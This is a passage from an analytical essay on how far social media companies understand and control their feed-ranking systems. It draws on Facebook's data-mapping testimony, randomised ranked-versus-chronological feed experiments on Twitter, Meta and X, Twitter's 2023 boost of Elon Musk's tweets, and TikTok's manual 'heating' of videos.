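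The engineers who wrote the memo also had a reason to make things sound bad. InsideHook's *Facebook Apparently Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing With Your Personal Data* gives the memo's title as "ABP Privacy Infra, Long Range Investments", so it was probably part of a request for money and staff. But the engineers' job was to control this data, and Facebook's representatives conceded part of what they wrote.

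The engineers blamed the problem on a "culture of open systems" meant to empower contributors, CPO Magazine reports. In other words, Facebook had let its teams use data freely, presumably because that helped them build things quickly, and had not kept track of where the data went. This began as neglect, but more than a decade of neglect can leave a system too tangled for anyone to trace without a huge effort.

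### What two engineers told a court

Testimony in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that harvested Facebook users' data for political advertising, supports this account. In March 2022 Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, asked two experienced Facebook engineers what personal data the company held in about 55 internal systems. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said, "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question." The Intercept (2022) published parts of the transcript.

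Zarashaw said that answering would take "a significant team effort", not that it was impossible. When Garrie remarked that someone must have a diagram, Zarashaw replied that Facebook's engineers rarely produced such documents and that the code was often its own design document. Zarashaw added that learning this on joining the company had been terrifying.

Garrie also asked how to find the systems that held what Facebook's software had guessed about users. Zarashaw didn't know. There was also no easy way to check whether the file that Facebook lets users download contains everything the company holds about them. Zarashaw said that finding what was missing would take even more work than creating the file had.

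Meta's spokeswoman, Dina El-Kassaby, told The Intercept that it was no surprise that a single engineer didn't know where all user data was. That is reasonable for a company of Facebook's size, but it doesn't address the missing documents. Companies keep such documents so that no single person has to know everything.

Another reason to be careful with the testimony is that Facebook was resisting an order to hand over data, and an engineer who says that nobody can find the data helps it resist. A former employee made a similar point about the memo to Motherboard, calling it a "damning admission" that also gave the company legal cover. In February 2023 the judge, Vince Chhabria, ordered Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, to pay about $925,000 for obstructing the case in bad faith. He wrote that the company and its lawyers "are not incompetent". According to the ABA Journal, Facebook had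 listed more than 180,000 additional documents as legally protected, then dropped that claim for more than 53,000 of them.

The ruling concerned how Facebook and its lawyers behaved in the lawsuit, and it doesn't show that Zarashaw's answers were false. The privacy engineers had written much the same thing for colleagues a year earlier, when they had no judge to persuade, and this makes the testimony considerably more believable.

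### Meta's reply in 2026

In September 2026, a Meta vice president told a New Mexico jury that criticisms of the company's data handling came from a lack of understanding, according to Law360's *Insider Critiques Of Meta Came From Ignorance, Jury Told*. The critics were Gibson Dunn, which had worked with Meta on an investigation, and Sheryl Sandberg, who had been Meta's chief operating officer.

The reply therefore does not directly answer the 2021 memo. It would be harder to use against that memo, which was written by privacy engineers on the team responsible for the advertising systems. And if the vice president was right about Sandberg, the company's second most senior executive did not understand how it handled data, which is a reason to doubt the company's control.

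In other testimony at the trial, a former employee said that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened Facebook's investigation of outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. If so, Facebook could have found out more about where its users' data had gone but did not want to pay for the work.

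*Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta had wilfully misled people on several subjects, including misinformation and users' control of their data. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Meta had already said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The verdict concerned the truth of Meta's public statements, so it doesn't settle whether engineers could have traced the data if they had tried.

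A court or regulator could settle that by picking one user and giving a well-staffed team at Meta several months to list every system that holds the person's data. If the team succeeded, the earlier ignorance existed because nobody had done the work, but if it failed despite good tools and enough people, the systems really were too complex to trace.

Being able to trace users' data would still reveal little about how well a company understands or controls its ranking. A company could know exactly which of Ruth's data reaches its ranking models without being able to explain why they predict that she will comment on the parking article. It could also set the weight on comments exactly as it likes, even after losing track of where her phone number went.

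## Randomised comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds

In October 2021, while newspapers were preparing stories from Haugen's files, Twitter published a study of its own ranking system. The company found that ranking helped right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in most of the countries it examined, and said it didn't know why. Outside researchers have since published experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X that also compare ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These studies measure political effects that most of Facebook's memos could report only as suspicions, so they are a good test of how much a firm could have known about its own system.

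### Twitter's unranked users

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank the home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old chronological feed. It also assigned new accounts to one feed or the other at random. By 2020 the chronological group included nearly two million accounts in daily use. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed.

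People in the holdout still got search results, trending topics and suggestions of accounts to follow, so software still influenced much of what they saw. Phone app users in the other group could temporarily switch to the newest tweets, but the researchers still counted them as users of the ranked feed. Both facts probably made the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true effect of ranking.

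Outsiders could not have made this comparison, because for years they couldn't see how many people had viewed a tweet. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) points out that without view counts, a researcher can't tell whether a post did well because people liked it or because the platform showed it to more people.

Twitter set up the holdout for business reasons, to improve the ranking and monitor its performance. The researchers first thought of using it to study political content in November 2019, more than three years later. They also planned to study abuse and misinformation, but in June 2020 they put politics first because the outside data on it were better. It seems that nobody had asked the question earlier, and nothing suggests that anyone at Twitter had blocked it.

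### How the audit measured amplification

Huszár and colleagues counted how many people saw at least one tweet from a given set, such as all the tweets by one party's members of parliament, on a given day. A person "saw" a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio is how much likelier users of the ranked feed were to see something from the set than users of the chronological feed:

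amplification ratio = (ranked users who saw a tweet from the set + 1) ÷ (4 × (chronological users who saw one + 1)) − 1

The 4 is there because the ranked group was four times as large as the holdout. Adding 1 to each count avoids dividing by zero when nobody in the holdout saw a tweet.

Suppose 10,000 people in the holdout and 60,000 in the ranked group see something from a party's politicians on one day. The ratio is 60,001 ÷ 40,004 − 1, or about 50%, so people in the ranked group were about 50% more likely to see something from those politicians. A ratio of 0% would mean that ranking made no difference, and a ratio of 100% would mean that it doubled the party's reach.

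The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Every major party had a ratio above zero, and some exceeded 200%. The ranked feed also included tweets from accounts a person didn't follow, for example when a friend had liked them, so some of the extra reach came from the larger pool of tweets and not from their order.

The comparison between parties is more informative. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. Germany was the exception, with no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada and the United Kingdom:

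| Country | Left-wing party | Ratio | Right-wing party | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals | 43% | Conservatives | 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour | 112% | Conservatives | 176% |

In Canada, ranking multiplied the Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43. The Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' was therefore 87% higher than it would have been under a chronological feed. In Britain, the Conservatives' reach relative to Labour's was 30% higher. The Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada, so ranking did not simply favour the governing party. Leaving out prime ministers and other senior officials made little difference to the results.

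Huszár and colleagues found no sign that ranking gave extreme parties an extra boost. Parties such as Vox in Spain, the AfD in Germany and La France insoumise generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter's ranking favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These findings are compatible because Huszár and colleagues classified parties, while the other study classified individual tweets, and a politician from a moderate party can write a very hostile tweet.

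Results for American news outlets were weaker and depended on who had rated the outlets' politics. By one set of ratings, ranking raised the reach of articles from left-wing outlets by 12% and from right-wing outlets by slightly more. These increases are much smaller than those for the parties, so the audit gives little support to the claim that Twitter greatly favoured right-wing news.

### Why parties differed when politicians did not

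Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians. Individual ratios ranged from below zero to about 400% and varied widely within every party. This finding and the result for whole parties can both be true because a party's reach counts each person only once.

Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the ranked and chronological groups are the same size. Each politician reaches 1,000 people in the chronological feed and 2,000 in the ranked feed, so each has a ratio of 100%. In the chronological feed, nobody sees both politicians from the same party. In the ranked feed, 1,000 people see both of Party A's politicians, but nobody sees both of Party B's.

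| | Chronological reach | Ranked reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each politician | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Party A | 2,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Party B | 2,000 | 4,000 | 100% |

Ranking affects all four politicians equally, but Party B gains twice as much as Party A. Right-wing parties may likewise have gained because their politicians reached more separate audiences, not because Twitter boosted the average right-wing politician more. If so, news reports that Twitter "favours right-wing politicians" would be true of the parties but not of individual politicians.

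A few very active politicians can also dominate a party's total. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the ratios many times with randomly drawn sets of each party's politicians, and the difference between left and right remained in six countries. Individual politicians may also have differed slightly by party, and the wide variation may have hidden this. The finding of no link therefore does not prove that ranking treated politicians of both sides equally.

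### What a chronological baseline leaves out

One of the two limits Huszár and colleagues name in their experiment is spillover between users, which also affects A/B tests. People in the holdout saw tweets that others had found in a ranked feed and retweeted, so ranking's effects were probably larger than the ratios indicate.

The experiment had also influenced the ranking it measured. Twitter regularly tested its models' predictions on people in the holdout and used the results to decide which features to release. A figure for the summer of 2020 therefore describes one version of a feed that changed over the years, and Twitter had tuned that version with the help of the same users. Staff had therefore also been comparing ranked and unranked users for years without looking at politics.

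The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes the Twitter audit as the best measurement so far of amplification on a real platform, but argues that chronological order is not a neutral baseline. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, and people find many of those accounts through the platform's recommendations.

The essay illustrates this with a simulation of 100 users with identical interests. For 50 rounds, the ranking unfairly boosts some of them, and users follow some of the accounts they are shown. The simulation then compares the ranked feed with a chronological one. Favoured accounts with a small remaining boost appear to be at a disadvantage, and even those with a very large boost seem to gain hardly anything. This is because their earlier advantage gave them extra followers, so the chronological feed is also full of their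 posts.

This criticism applies only partly to Twitter's holdout. Its members had never had a ranked home feed, so that feed could not have directly influenced whom they followed, though Twitter's account suggestions and friends' retweets could have. The problem is much worse for an experiment that switches off the ranked feed for people who have used it for years.

### The explanation Twitter said it still needed

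Twitter wrote in its announcement that the study identified "what is happening", but that explaining why was "significantly more difficult" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. It said amplification would be a problem if it came from the algorithm's design rather than how people used it. Telling these apart would require "further root cause analysis", which would also show what, if anything, the company should change.

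The distinction is less clear than Twitter made it sound. Suppose one party's supporters reply to tweets more often, and the scoring formula gives many points for a reply. The party then gains from its supporters' behaviour, but only because Twitter's staff chose to reward replies. An analysis of which parts of the system mattered could still have been useful. For example, Twitter could have lowered the weight on replies for a random group of users and checked whether the gap between the parties shrank.

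Several Twitter departments, including policy and communications, began reviewing the manuscript on 27 August 2020, and none of the reviewers asked for changes. The researchers first showed it to a journal editor a month after the review began. Staff had therefore known about the result for more than a year when Twitter announced it in October 2021, but the announcement still offered no explanation for it.

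Twitter doesn't appear to have published the root-cause analysis. Its machine-learning ethics team was responsible for it, and Gizmodo reported that about half a dozen members said they had lost their jobs in the layoffs of November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Fortune (2023), former employees had told Wired that the team was working on "important new research on political bias" at the time. It isn't clear whether this was the promised analysis.

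Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, said that people wrongly saw such work as part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2023). But the new management was cutting thousands of jobs across the company, so the closure doesn't prove that it wanted to stop this research in particular. By closing the team, management still gave up the best chance of an answer, so X's ignorance from then on was at least partly its own choice. The earlier delay looks more like real difficulty, since staff who wanted the explanation and had access to the system had not published one in two years.

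### Later attempts at an explanation

A right-wing advantage can appear even when the ranking contains no political preference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, built a simulated Twitter to test how an audit's design affects its conclusion. They trained models on the likes and retweets of volunteers who had installed a browser add-on, then generated feeds for 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. The simulation ranked each tweet by adding the probability that the user would like it to the probability that they would retweet it.

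Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics and found that this ranking mostly showed people more tweets from their own side than a chronological feed did. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members of parliament and 31% fewer from the centrist LREM. Across all users, the ranking showed tweets by far-right members 70% more often, which on its own could suggest, as Twitter concluded, that ranking favoured the right.

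There was one odd exception. Far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, apparently because both were hostile to elites.

The simulation also exposed a weakness in Twitter's measure, which counts how many people saw a party's tweets but not how often they saw them. Among far-left users, 10% fewer saw at least one tweet from the left-wing party La France insoumise in the ranked feed, but total views of the party's tweets were 34% higher, an increase that Twitter's measure would have missed while recording the drop in viewers.

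Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not copy Twitter's actual models or include how a real system learns from what it has just shown. Their results therefore offer a possible explanation for Twitter's finding but do not prove it. Data from real users give some support. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who followed them. That group had only 51 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%.

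A different explanation is that right-wing accounts post more of what the ranking rewards. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) examined the visibility of accounts on Twitter in February 2023, after Musk bought it but before he renamed it X. It reused data from the study of divisive tweets mentioned above, in which 806 Americans supplied their ranked and chronological feeds from the same moments. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched 188 right-leaning people with 188 similar left-leaning ones.

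Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than left-leaning ones in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans. Efstratiou and colleagues then tried to predict how much each of 2,667 accounts had gained or lost. They allowed for each account's political leaning, follower count and verification type, and for how often its tweets stirred up conflict. They also checked whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since the takeover.

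After accounting for all of this, being right-leaning no longer made any difference. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating tweets or had received Musk's attention, and his attention was the strongest positive factor. Right-leaning accounts had more of both. About 30% of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts, and Musk had interacted with 99 of them, compared with about 48 expected by chance.

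But left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with politically neutral ones after these adjustments. Political leaning therefore still mattered, unless it stood in for something the researchers didn't measure. Their model also accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between accounts. Musk may well have replied to people because the ranking had already put them in his feed, in which case his attention was partly a result of their visibility.

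Musk's influence can't explain a pattern that Twitter found in 2020, but a reward for agitating tweets could. That explanation would also fit what Facebook's data scientists had written about outrage on their own platform. However, the two Twitter studies had opposite results for politicians. In 2020, legislators' tweets reached many more people in the ranked feed, while in 2023 the accounts of American government officials lost visibility. Either the system had changed or the two groups were too different to compare, so an explanation of the 2023 pattern may not apply to 2020.

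### The Meta experiments during the 2020 election

While Twitter's researchers were preparing their paper, academics were running a similar experiment with Meta, in the same 2020 election project that tested feeds without reshares. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed from late September to late December 2020 and left the rest on the normal ranked one. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that the experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and that Meta could not censor the findings.

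People with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But over three months the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes another of the project's experiments, in which reducing posts from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either.

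Many readers took the results as good news for Facebook's ranking, particularly the finding that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that this was not Facebook's usual ranking. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to limit false claims of election fraud. These changes were part of the emergency programme under which Meta later capped live video, and the published study of the experiment did not report them.

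Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency changes using a separate dataset from Meta on how often people viewed news links. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. They concluded that the changes might account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage.

If the share of untrustworthy material in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been roughly 78 without them, still 22% below the chronological feed. The gap without them would have been larger than 22% if the changes took effect only around election day, nearly halfway through the experiment.

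So the objection probably weakens the finding without reversing it. The calculation is only approximate, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. The 24% figure also compares two periods, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed after the election. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* mentioned the emergency measures in its coverage of the experiments. But readers could not have known from the study itself that the ranking system had changed partway through.

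The emergency changes may be better evidence of Facebook's control over its ranking than the experiment they interfered with. If they caused most of the 24% drop, Facebook could correct a harmful effect of that ranking across the whole platform within weeks once it decided to. The company later withdrew the measures. According to internal documents and interviews that Bagchi and colleagues cite, some employees believed it did so for the sake of growth. That would fit the owner-control reading. But the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, so outsiders can't tell what Facebook would have lost by keeping them.

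### The X experiment of 2023

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers could therefore run their experiment without the company's help by paying people to use the feed they were assigned.

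The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for an average of seven weeks, then asked them about politics.

Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed:

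| Outcome | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 |

On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small, but the margin of error excludes zero. People did not change their party allegiance or come to dislike the other party more. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to be sure.

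Switching the ranked feed off had no such effect. People who moved from it to the chronological feed ended up with much the same opinions as those who kept it. This agrees with the Meta result and suggests why that result may have been misleading. If a ranked feed changes people's opinions early on and the change lasts, an experiment that removes the feed years later will show no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who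 had never switched. Going back to chronological order would not have removed those posts.

*The Myth of the Algorithm* makes the same point in its criticism of chronological baselines, and here there is evidence for it from real users. That evidence is more limited than the evidence for the change in opinions, because only about 560 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and even fewer supplied the contents of their feeds.

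Another reason for caution about the claim that switching off the ranked feed doesn't undo its effect is that the experiment compared two different groups of people. Nobody moved to the ranked feed and then back. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these traits didn't change the result, but people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may also differ in personality and may react to it more strongly. An experiment that switched the same people to the ranked feed and back would test the claim directly.

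The timing makes it hard to say whether anyone at X intended the effect. Musk had owned the company for more than six months by then, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. His interventions in the ranking may have contributed. But Twitter had found that its ranking favoured right-wing parties in 2020, under earlier managers who published the finding, so the ranking could tilt this way without the owner intending it.

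### Whether a firm could have foreseen these effects

*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review article, says that Facebook's history shows "how little control engineers actually have over eventual outcomes" when people and ranking respond to each other. The review bases this on changes in Facebook's ranking goals, so it interprets events like those of 2018 rather than adding evidence. The randomised comparisons test this more directly, because they measure the size of an effect that somebody would have had to predict.

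No engineer could have predicted from Twitter's scoring formula that ranking would give Canada's Conservatives a large advantage over the Liberals but make no clear difference between the main parties in Germany. These outcomes depended on who followed whom in each country, how much politicians' audiences overlapped and what people replied to. Even after seeing the results, Twitter's own researchers could not say which of these factors mattered.

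Anyone who knew that the formula rewarded replies could have guessed that quarrelsome accounts would gain, and that if one side of politics quarrelled more, it would gain more. A Facebook employee made the first of these guesses in 2017, about emoji reactions rather than replies. Such guesses would have been a reason to check for a political effect, but not enough to say which side would benefit.

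These effects were much easier to measure than to predict. Twitter's holdout was already running, and the researchers had a manuscript ready less than a year after they got the time and staff to use it to study politics. Gauthier and colleagues measured changes in opinion by paying a few thousand participants, without any access to X's systems. The difficulty of predicting the effects therefore excuses a firm for being surprised at first, but it is a poor excuse for still not knowing about them four years later.

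Firms have a legitimate reason to hesitate before surveying their users' politics and adjusting the ranking in response, because they would be accused of manipulating elections whichever way they adjusted it. Twitter's researchers were careful about this, and used public records of party membership instead of guessing anyone's views from their tweets.

But Twitter could have looked for the effect on which accounts people follow without asking anyone about politics. It had randomly assigned new accounts to the holdout since 2016, so it had large groups of people who had joined at the same time, some with a ranked feed and some without. It could have compared which politicians and news outlets each group went on to follow. This comparison would have tested the effect of switching ranking on, which Meta's experiment did not, and would have included far more people than Gauthier and colleagues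 could afford to pay.

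## Cases in which owners ordered a ranking result

In February 2023, three months after Twitter laid off the team meant to explain its political tilt, Elon Musk wanted more people to see his tweets. His engineers arranged it within a day, apparently without working out why his reach had been low. TikTok, Amazon and Facebook have also reportedly produced particular ranking results on request, by other methods. These cases are the strongest evidence for the view that owners control their ranking systems, although the firms varied widely in how precisely they could produce the results they wanted.

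### How Twitter boosted its owner

On 12 February 2023 Musk and President Joe Biden each tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles, who were playing in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions, Twitter's count of how often people have viewed a tweet. Musk had more than three times as many followers, but his tweet got only a little over 9.1 million before he deleted it. (The deletion makes the comparison slightly unfair, since the count might have gone on rising.)

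Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. Musk flew to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand an explanation. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James, who also worked at Twitter, asked on the company's Slack for anyone who could write software to help with a "high urgency" problem. About 80 people worked on it. Musk's deputies had told the engineers that weekend that they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix his engagement.

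Twitter's engineers had several explanations to look into. Huge numbers of people had blocked or muted Musk in recent months, which would reduce his reach. The ranking system also seemed to have a fault. It normally favoured accounts whose tweets did well, but by some internal estimates Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as engineers thought they should. People might also have become less interested in him. One of Twitter's two remaining principal engineers had told Musk so shortly before, and Musk had fired that engineer, so the people working through the night had little reason to pursue this explanation.

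By Monday afternoon, Twitter's engineers had released code that let Musk's tweets skip the filters meant to pick out the best content, multiplied his scores by 1,000, and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk.

Suppose the two best posts available for Ruth, a Twitter user, score 0.41 and 0.38. She has no interest in Musk, so the model gives his latest tweet a score of 0.002. Multiplying that by 1,000 raises it to 2.0, which puts the tweet at the top of her feed. Any tweet of his with an original score above 0.00041 would have ranked above both posts. The engineers didn't have to know why the model predicted so little interest, because the multiplier outweighed its prediction.

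People who opened the app that Monday, including millions who didn't follow Musk, saw a dozen or more of his tweets and replies. According to one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers were now seeing his tweets. Musk sent some of Monday's tweets during calls with the engineers to test whether their changes were working. After users complained, he promised "adjustments", and by Tuesday the engineers had lowered the factor but not removed it.

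The episode shows that Twitter's control over its ranking was very strong but crude. It could put one account at the top of almost any feed, but it couldn't calculate in advance how large a boost would give Musk the reach he thought he deserved without annoying everyone else, so it set the boost far too high and then reduced it. The flooding of feeds with his posts should have been easy to foresee, since the engineers had just switched off the rules that prevented it.

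### Musk's denial and what researchers measured

On 17 February Musk tweeted that several media organisations had wrongly reported that his tweets "were boosted above normal levels" (full statement in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*). He said that a review of his likes and views over six months, especially in proportion to his followers, showed the reports were false, but he acknowledged a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. According to Mollman's *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (2023), he also said that Platformer's source was a "disgruntled employee" who had been on leave for months, and that Twitter would sue. Platformer's two reporters called that "completely false" and stood by the story.

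Musk's wording leaves some room for both accounts. If he thought his reach before the Super Bowl was abnormally low, he could believe that a boost had only restored it to normal. But the increase was so large that it is hard to defend as a return to normal. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology extracted figures through Twitter's data service and found that Musk's impressions rose by 737% in the hours when engineers had reportedly made the change. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that his daily total nearly tripled.

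*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) compares Musk's account with Biden's. From 13 to 16 February, Musk's impressions per tweet rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month, while Biden's showed no such rise. Musk doesn't seem to have been tweeting more, since the sample contains 20 of his tweets per day for those four days and about 24 per day for the previous eight.

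They also divided the likes, replies and retweets on each tweet by its number of views, and this rate did not change. If Musk had written unusually good tweets that week, a larger share of the people who saw them should have responded, so the steady rate suggests that Twitter was showing ordinary tweets to more people. The steady rate is less useful against Musk's claim that a bug was responsible, because a bug would also have shown ordinary tweets to more people. Such a bug would mainly have helped accounts that reply a lot, as Musk does, so the president's account is probably not a good comparison for testing that claim. Comparing Musk with other frequent repliers would have distinguished a bug from a deliberate boost.

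Even without that comparison, Platformer's account is much more likely to be right, because it is specific about the code and closely fits the timing of the rise. Musk's alternative rests on a review he described in one tweet. However, all these measurements use Twitter's own impression counts, and Platformer itself thinks there are good reasons to doubt their accuracy.

Evidence from people's actual feeds avoids that problem. In the sample of 376 Americans that Efstratiou and colleagues matched by politics, Musk appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 people and the chronological feeds of 94. Biden's official account appeared in 68 ranked feeds and 74 chronological ones. The feeds date from 11 to 27 February, so nearly all come from after the change. Without feeds from January, nobody can say how much of Musk's advantage came from the multiplier and how much he would have had anyway because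 more participants followed him than any other account.

The boost also had effects outside the feed. #BlockElon, a call to block Musk, became the top trending hashtag on Twitter on 15 February. A small group had already been using it, but Gravino and colleagues found that its use grew more than tenfold and that many who adopted it stopped retweeting him. The boost also gave Musk a larger audience and more influence on what people discussed. Over the following days, words from his tweets appeared 62% more often in other people's posts about him on Facebook and 70% more often on Instagram. The number of new people quoting his tweets soon returned to its earlier trend.

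### Whether X boosted Musk again in 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared his account with those of other prominent political figures and found a sudden change around that time. The last row below is a rough calculation from their figures.

| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
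| Likes | +186% | +130% |
| Retweets per view | +42% | +61% |

The percentage rise in Musk's views was more than twice that of the other accounts, which could mean that X had boosted him. But the pattern differs from February 2023, when his tweets got more views and the rate of response stayed flat. In July 2024 people also became more likely to retweet the posts they saw, and this increase was larger for the other accounts than for Musk. That looks at least partly like a real surge of interest in politics.

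An obvious cause for such a surge was the attempt to assassinate Trump on the day of the endorsement. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the working paper does not mention the attempt. The blog also notes that the study covers only ten accounts and compares Democratic politicians with right-wing commentators and Trump's son. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can know for certain without access to the company's systems. Their study is weak evidence of a deliberate change, but it is a good reason to ask X for its records.

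For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X in October and November 2024 and collected more than nine million tweets from the accounts' ranked feeds, a method that doesn't depend on X's view counts. Thirty of the accounts followed nobody. Among the 20 users that X recommended most to those 30 accounts, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%. This tilt was close to a default, because X had no information about these accounts except settings such as their age and three interests, which the researchers had picked at random.

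The default feed for new accounts could lean right without anyone having ordered it. X may show new accounts whatever is popular, and by 2024 its most popular political accounts may have leaned right. The audit had no earlier period for comparison, so it can't distinguish that explanation from a decision by Musk.

The audit is evidence against a repeat of the 2023 method. The test accounts that followed Democrats and left-leaning media saw less of Musk than politically balanced accounts did, and no other user lost as much exposure in their feeds. A multiplier of 1,000 would have pushed him to the top of their feeds too. A smaller boost remains possible, because Musk could appear less often to left-leaning accounts than to balanced ones and still appear more often than he would have without a boost.

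There is also no good evidence that engineers deliberately boosted Musk's allies. Accounts he had interacted with by early 2023 were visible to an average of only about 1.5 more of the 376 people, and ordinary ranking could produce that difference by treating his interactions as a sign of interest.

Outsiders could settle the question with a dated history of X's ranking settings. The company's public code wouldn't be enough, since Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 13 models, lists and settings that the live system depends on but the public code leaves out. European regulators can demand more than the public code. In January 2026 the European Commission announced that it was extending an inquiry, begun in 2023, into how X manages the risks of its ranking (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

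### Videos that TikTok staff chose

TikTok's staff have had a more precise tool than Twitter's multiplier. They enter a target number of views for a video, and the system makes sure the video reaches it, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed the practice, which the company called "heating", based on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

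TikTok's "MINT Heating Playbook" was an internal manual on "heating", in which staff chose videos to promote. PetaPixel's *TikTok Admits Its Own Employees Can Decide What Videos Go Viral* (2023) quotes the manual's definition of heating as boosting videos into the main feed "to achieve a certain number of video views". Heated videos made up about 1–2% of daily views. Gizmodo reported that, according to the manual, this could have "a significant impact on overall core metrics". TikTok's staff therefore had to allow for heating when they read the company's own figures.

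TikTok confirmed that some employees could promote videos by hand, a practice known as heating. It said the purpose was to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators" to its users, according to Search Engine Journal. Former employees told Forbes that the company also used heating to court influencers and brands, offering extra views in exchange for partnerships. Both accounts may be true, since a celebrity who joins TikTok benefits the company and interests users. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step.

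Heating gives TikTok staff very fine control over a video's view count, but views are easy for TikTok to control. The app plays videos automatically, so it can produce a view by itself and can presumably keep showing a video until the count reaches the target. It can't produce likes or new followers that way. Staff can also order a million views without knowing why the video wasn't spreading on its own. Heating is weaker evidence about owners than the Twitter case, because the published accounts describe employees using a routine tool and don't show an executive choosing the videos.

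### TikTok's report on "not attractive subjects"

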